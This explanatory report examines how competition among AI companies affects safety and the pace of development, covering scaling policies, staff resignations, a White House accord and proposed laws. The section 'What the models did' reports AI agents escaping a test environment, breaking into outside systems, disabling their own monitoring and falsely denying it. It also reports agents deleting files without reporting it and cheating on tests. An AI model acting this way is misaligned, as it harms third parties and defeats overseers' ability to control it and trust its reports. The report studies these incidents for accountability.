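| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it apply in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead | No, because OpenAI is level with it |
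| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | To match those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does | Probably not, because one careless competitor is enough to rule it out |
| One competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Possibly |

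So probably nothing in this list would force Anthropic to pause now, and its commitment to pause unilaterally has become optional. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it used that freedom to delay a training run.

Competition was the main official reason for the change, but it can't be the whole explanation. The old exception already allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules if rivals did not keep up, and the company wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also gave two technical reasons. The first was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that newer models were out before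 they ended. The second was that no company could achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models on its own, such as security against the top-priority operations of the best state hackers. A promise to pause until it had them might have stopped its work for a very long time. Technical difficulty probably made the old promise impractical, and competition made the consequences of keeping it seem unacceptable.

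Williams and Freund also say the old rules gave a company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since it would then have to pause. They were critical of the new policy at first, but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many critics simply think that Anthropic broke its word.

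The claim that a lab pausing alone could make the world less safe is also disputable. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent when only one lab almost stops its capability research. But the labs in that model are all equally careful, whereas Anthropic assumes that the rivals who would overtake it are less careful, which every lab has reason to believe about the others.

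### The people who left

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they work under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the dangers and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

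Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger's reply is in some ways stronger evidence than the resignation, because he still works at the company and was admitting a weakness in his own field. People who resign in public are the most dissatisfied, so their resignations can't show how common their views are. But Hubinger admitted a technical failure. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a company without rivals wouldn't know either, though it would have more time to find out.

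David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the rigour of nuclear plants, and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

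Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI for habitually releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the models' abilities (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had also delayed a model over safety concerns. Robinson's complaint is about haste, and competition is only one possible cause. Software companies have long released products early and fixed them later, because this works well when the failures are small.

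On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave. Whether this is good advice depends on how many decisions such people can change from the inside. If Robinson is right, even the person in charge of the launch safety reports could change few of them. But if safety-minded staff leave, their replacements may object less, and outsiders would lose potential witnesses. Staff have the most power when they act together. OpenAI's employees forced the company to bring back Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave all at once, whereas a company can replace people who leave one at a time.

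### What the models did

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July several agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*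 (2026).

These cases can't show that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals, because a company that looks for incidents and publishes them will have a longer public list. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, notices 20 and publishes 19, while another has 100, notices 10 and publishes none. The first company would look much less safe, even though it had fewer than half as many incidents.

The basic cause is technical. Developers reward a model in training for getting results, and some models learn to get them by *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. An Anthropic study in August found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehaviour. Cost and haste probably contributed too. OpenAI added much heavier monitoring in August, and might have caught some of these agents sooner if it had done so earlier.

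Outside tests allow a fairer comparison between companies. In July AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat in hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking systems outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1 per cent. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists rates of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked.

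In December the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary work. Each agent went through 25 scenarios several times. In one, the user asked the agent to free space in storage shared by several teams, and an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

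| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Competition doesn't lead every company to the same result. All these companies compete in the same market, yet the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. AISI's researchers think cheating depends largely on how a developer trains its model, and the wide range of cheating rates among Google's models fits that view. The companies' ranking can also change quickly. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in July and less in December, though the two tests differed.

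Models from the two leading companies had the seven lowest rates, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest. This roughly matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which companies that are behind have to take more risk to catch up. But the leaders also have more money, compute and experienced researchers, so a laggard might cheat its customers less if it had the same resources. Competition, cost and technical difficulty explain the results about equally well.

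### The case that competition improves safety

A company that lets an AI agent work unsupervised for hours needs to know that the agent did the work. OpenAI and Anthropic sell many such agents to businesses, so competition gives each of them a reason to reduce cheating by its agents, even if neither cares about safety for its own sake.

Companies also take precautions that few customers would pay for. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to trick the model into helping with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These protections take work and annoy honest biologists, and both companies could have left them out. The protection is incomplete because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within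 24 attempts.

Rivals have copied each other's precautions too. Eleven companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Some also copied Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, which had been voluntary. Legislators would have had a harder time showing that the requirement was practical if no competitor had already adopted a framework.

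Some companies have accepted delays. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic also accepted a delay in November. These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always override safety, but they followed a summer of incidents and resignations, so fear of another accident probably explains them better than competition to be safer does.

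Outsiders also test more than they used to. Besides government testers, OpenAI has let in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who study its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover talks with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of results, but OpenAI still chooses whom to let in. The labs have also accepted common safety controls in the White House accord of September 2026. Shared testing makes care less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company can prove to customers and regulators that it was more careful than its rivals.

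### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic was founded on a bet that a safety-minded company with a leading model would raise standards for everyone, a process it calls a "race to the top". The company adopts a precaution and shows that it can still sell its models. Customers, employees and officials then ask its rivals why they don't do the same. A company far behind the frontier could not do this, because its example would not show what a leading model needs.

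Anthropic reports that the frameworks and filters spread, but that another hope mostly failed. It had expected evidence that a model had reached a dangerous threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the evidence was ambiguous. The precautions that spread were affordable, since Anthropic found its third level of safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. It now only recommends the next level of security, meant to stop most attacks by leading states, for the industry as a whole.

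The main objection to having a careful company at the frontier is that it adds another competitor. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 75 per cent with three. For the third lab to make the world safer, its example has to reduce the danger by more than 22 percentage points, or about 29 per cent of the total. Those figures rest on invented assumptions, and in Polborn's model extra competitors reduce the danger. But Anthropic's models have also helped its rivals directly, if the company's own claims about distillation are right.

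Anthropic's defenders reply that its researchers and investors would otherwise have joined other labs, so the industry might have moved just as fast with less attention to safety. That is plausible for the first years, when OpenAI would probably have kept many of the people who left to found Anthropic. It is less convincing now that Anthropic has one of the two best models and helps set the pace. Anthropic's participation in the race can still improve safety if rivals copy its more burdensome precautions, such as its regular reports on the danger of models it uses only internally. When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

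## Does competition speed up AI development?

Competition gets AI models to the public sooner. It has probably sped up the research behind them too, mostly by attracting money, but nobody has measured by how much. To measure that, researchers would have to know how fast AI would have advanced with fewer developers.

### How rivals speed up and slow down research

Competition forces a company to release models sooner and spend more on the next one, because it can't hold back a better model without losing customers. Competition also brings in capital, since an investor who can't buy into the leader can back a challenger.

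Rivals also learn from each other. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (139.7 against 135.8), so OpenAI had to find a new advantage.

But rivals also waste effort by duplicating each other's research. Suppose three labs spend $10 billion each on research, and $6 billion of each budget goes to discovering the same things. Together they spend $30 billion to learn what one lab could have learned for $18 billion. In that case, competition speeds up research only if a lone developer would have invested less than $18 billion.

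Secrecy causes much of this duplication. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Staff who change companies spread some of these secrets, but they also leave projects unfinished.

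Dividing the industry's compute among labs, as happens in some of the theorists' models, could also cause them to miss good ideas. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Three labs with a third of the chips each might test it, see little benefit and drop it.

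Studies of other industries have found that competition can speed up innovation or slow it down. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2005) found that British industries innovated most at moderate levels of competition. Closely matched companies innovate to get ahead of their rivals, while companies far behind may give up if catching up would earn them little. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) simulated the market for computer processors without AMD and found that Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 per cent faster, though higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. People keep a processor for years, so a monopolist has to build a better one to sell them another. AI customers pay by the month or the token, so a lone AI company could keep earning money from an old model. Competition therefore probably has a more positive effect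 on the speed of AI development than it had on processors.

### How fast is AI advancing?

According to Epoch AI, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Between June and November 2026, the record rose from 162 to 174, about twice the 14-point yearly rate, though only a few models produced that increase.

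The index measures what released models can do, but it doesn't identify why they improved. Epoch AI points out that the index's earlier acceleration, in 2024, roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on a test that gives models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. Both findings suggest a technical cause, though competition may still have determined how quickly developers adopted the new method.

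*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability of the right token rose by 2 per cent a year at the old rate and rises by 17 per cent a year at the new one.

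Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, and two indices of general capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason for the mismatch may be that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

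The acceleration may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a stall in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, research is now moving more slowly than the steep part of the curve suggests.

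A third measure is how well models choose research experiments, which Sherburn (2026) tested in *TasteVal*. A model plans experiments on one of eight research problems, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. A model that reaches the best human expert's score with half the computing power gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.4. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

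Yet the models' final scores show no such acceleration. Suppose an expert reaches 80 points after 17 hours of computing and only 82 after 40. A model that reaches 82 after 17 hours has a multiplier of about 2.4, although it is only two points ahead of the expert. When extra computing adds little to the score, a small improvement in the score greatly increases the multiplier.

None of these measures can show that competition is the cause, because rivalry, compute, data and help from AI have all increased together. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer with no competitors could also have used those published improvements, if others had still had a reason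 to publish them.

The best evidence would come from a sudden change in competition that had nothing to do with technology. The US government created one in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days, but that was too short a time to show whether rivals' research slowed.

### More releases, similar progress

Developers now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. The table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores for Anthropic's Opus models.

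| Model | Released | Days since the previous one | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | | 143.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 150.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | 161.6 |

The average interval between updates fell from 86 days for the first three to 56 for the next three. But the score rose at a rate of 17 points a year in the first period and 14 in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic was delivering similar progress in smaller updates. It had also started a more powerful line of models, Mythos and Fable, so the Opus scores understate what its researchers achieved in 2026. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus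 5, and that users had begun complaining about Opus 5 within a week. Anthropic therefore probably releases some updates early to fix problems with the previous one.

### What companies did when a rival got ahead

Google changed its plans after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had announced a chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had kept it from the general public. In December *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. The technology already existed, so competition brought Bard's release forward. Catching up in research took much longer. No Google model on Epoch AI's list matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, until Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024.

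DeepSeek's R1 may not have sped up OpenAI's release of o3-mini, which came out 11 days later. Sam Altman did say after R1 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but the company had announced o3-mini in December 2024 and already planned to release it around the end of January. R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's openness. Altman admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019.

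In December 2025, two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, OpenAI declared a "code red". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out about ten days later. That is far too little time to develop a model, and OpenAI's Fidji Simo said it had been in development for months.

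The alarm might have sped up later models. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's best score rose by 12 points a year in the eight months before GPT-5.2 and by 18 points a year in the four months after it. However, each score has a margin of error of about three points, and if gw is right, OpenAI's next big improvement drew on two years of earlier work. These episodes are good evidence that a rival can change release dates, priorities and publication policy within weeks, but much weaker evidence that it can make research faster.

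### Can a small lead grow?

AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose developer A builds its first new generation of AI in six months, and each generation then cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. Developer B progresses at the same pace but starts six months later.

| Months since A started | Generations A has built | Generations B has built | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
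| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 28 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

B stays six months behind A, but A's lead in capability grows because progress is speeding up. The lead would also grow in months if A's better models brought in more money for chips, or if A hid methods that B would otherwise have copied.

AI may have begun to speed up its own development. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the public part of the data as one large jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times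 as fast as before. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Diminishing returns are one of several things that could keep the gap from growing. If each generation needs 25 per cent more work than the last, but each unit of work takes a fifth less time, the two effects cancel out (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Every generation then takes six months, and A stays one generation ahead.

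Limited compute could also hold A back. If a project needs five weeks of thinking and coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments, AI that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast shortens it from ten weeks to 5.5, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Better-chosen experiments need less compute, which is why TasteVal matters here. With Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, the waiting would fall to 2.2 weeks and research would be 3.7 times as fast. Techniques that work only at a large scale still need more chips, though Davidson expects this to slow AI-driven progress only a little.

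AI also remains weak at some of the judgement that research requires. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The speed of part of the work would therefore still depend on people.

A lead can also shrink through diffusion, the spread of methods to rivals. Reasoning models spread in about four months, partly because anyone could use o1-preview and see that the approach worked. Diffusion is likely to slow when a lead is most valuable, because a developer that keeps its best AI for its own researchers gives rivals much less to learn from.

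### What a growing lead would do to the race

If leads grow, a delay of the same length sets a developer back further. In the example, a month of safety tests sets A back by a sixth of a generation at the start. By the eighth generation, which takes A about five and a half weeks to build, the same month sets it back by most of a generation. The pressure to skip tests would therefore be greatest when the models were most powerful. B could not close the gap by working at the same pace as A, so it would be more tempted to take risks or steal A's weights.

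A developer that expected this would also give more of its chips to research and fewer to customers. Customers would then have less influence over how careful it was, and outsiders could no longer judge its progress from its releases.

Developers can have reason to hurry even if they aren't sure that the leader would gain a permanent lead. Suppose first place is normally worth $100 billion more than second, but $2 trillion more if the leader can never be caught. A developer that sees a 10 per cent chance of a permanent lead values first place at (0.9 × $100 billion) + (0.1 × $2,000 billion) = $290 billion more than second, nearly three times as much as a developer that rules it out.

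## What has been tried to slow the competition?

AI companies have delayed their own models, jointly promised safety controls and asked governments for binding rules. Senators have proposed laws, and campaigners have gone to court. So far, nothing limits the speed of all the main competitors. Such a measure would have to cover Chinese developers as well as American ones, restrict research on capabilities instead of only auditing safety, and let outsiders see who was breaking it.

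### Companies that hold back alone

The most radical promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

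OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI to trigger its charter's promise to stop competing. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded out of concern for safety, now has a model about as good as OpenAI's, and OpenAI is still competing with it. Nobody can say for certain whether that breaks the promise, because the charter contains no test an outsider could apply.

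Appeals to stop have not worked either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That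 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

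A six-week delay in getting a new model can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days, because its researchers keep working with the models they already have. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster, getting it 42 days late loses about two and a half days of research. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic repeats it for each new model. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

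If Anthropic delays, it could lose its place at the top while hardly slowing the industry, because OpenAI is level with it and has not promised to wait.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

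1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
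4. An independent committee of the board hears from all these people and makes sure that the company acts.

The fourth layer would make it harder for executives to suppress a safety warning, because the warning would also go to the board. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

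The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution, Basu reports.

No Chinese developer signed it, and it also doesn't limit how fast companies develop models. A company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

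An earlier promise was stronger on paper. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause.

### Calls for rules that bind everyone

Many people inside the companies want someone else to set the pace of AI development. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its own page, dated July 2026, gives 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

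The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the option exists if people need it. It does not ask for a slowdown itself, and this modest scope probably helps explain why so many senior people could sign. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

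On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay proposing three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have. Democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

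In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began training the model or using it internally. It would also publish serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
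- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **A power to block.** The government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.

The speed limit is the most original part. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide margins, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Because the wait has a fixed length, it would hold companies back more as progress sped up.

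Lifland likes the waiting period but doubts that a government should set the pace by judging whether each model is safe enough. He would instead cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. With a cap, nobody has to judge whether a model is safe, which is a considerable advantage because Anthropic found that its own tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold. But someone would have to decide what counts as research, and companies would gradually get more out of the permitted compute as their methods improved.

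Amodei's rivals made their own statements on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold under this plan. Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. These statements all support common limits for companies, but they differ on what to limit.

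### Congress and the courts

Congress had passed none of this by early December. In September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would make companies build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models. Rand Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

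On 29 September, the day of the accord, the Democrat Mark Warner also sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. A single senator can block such a request, so neither failure shows what a majority wanted. But talks on a joint bill had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

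Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the main obstacle to action is that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show they have lost money or property, which is difficult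 when the main harm is in the future.

| Attempt | Whom does it bind? | Does it limit speed? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise | OpenAI, by its own judgement | Yes, if OpenAI applies it | No |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Slightly | Partly, through embedded evaluators |
| White House accord | Nobody legally, though six American companies signed | No | Partly, through auditors |
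| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | No, it asks for the tools to do so | It asks for tools to make this possible |
| Amodei's proposed law | Developers under American law, if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes, through evaluators and testers |
| Kennedy's bill | Developers under American law, if Congress passes it | No, it requires an off switch | Probably, by testing the switch |
| Sanders's bill | Developers under American law, if Congress passes it | It forbids superintelligence | Only with an agreed test for superintelligence |
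| The November lawsuit | Five American companies, if it succeeds | Yes | Partly, through the court |

### Do rules protect the leaders?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, but the many companies that build small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take about 0.07 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

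A law can avoid most of this by covering only frontier models. A start-up that wants to build one already needs billions of dollars for compute, so another $50 million would rarely decide whether it could compete. But such a law would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather have companies slow down on their own and let product liability discipline them. Anthropic has tried slowing down on its own, and Lifland's estimate suggests that this achieves little. Amodei wants to keep liability but add regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants states to be free to go beyond the federal rules. That would be an odd request from a company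 seeking only to protect itself, although a start-up would find 50 sets of rules harder to follow than Anthropic would.

### Would China overtake?

A law that slows only American labs gives Chinese ones time to catch up. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down by less than the American lead and protecting that lead with tighter chip controls.

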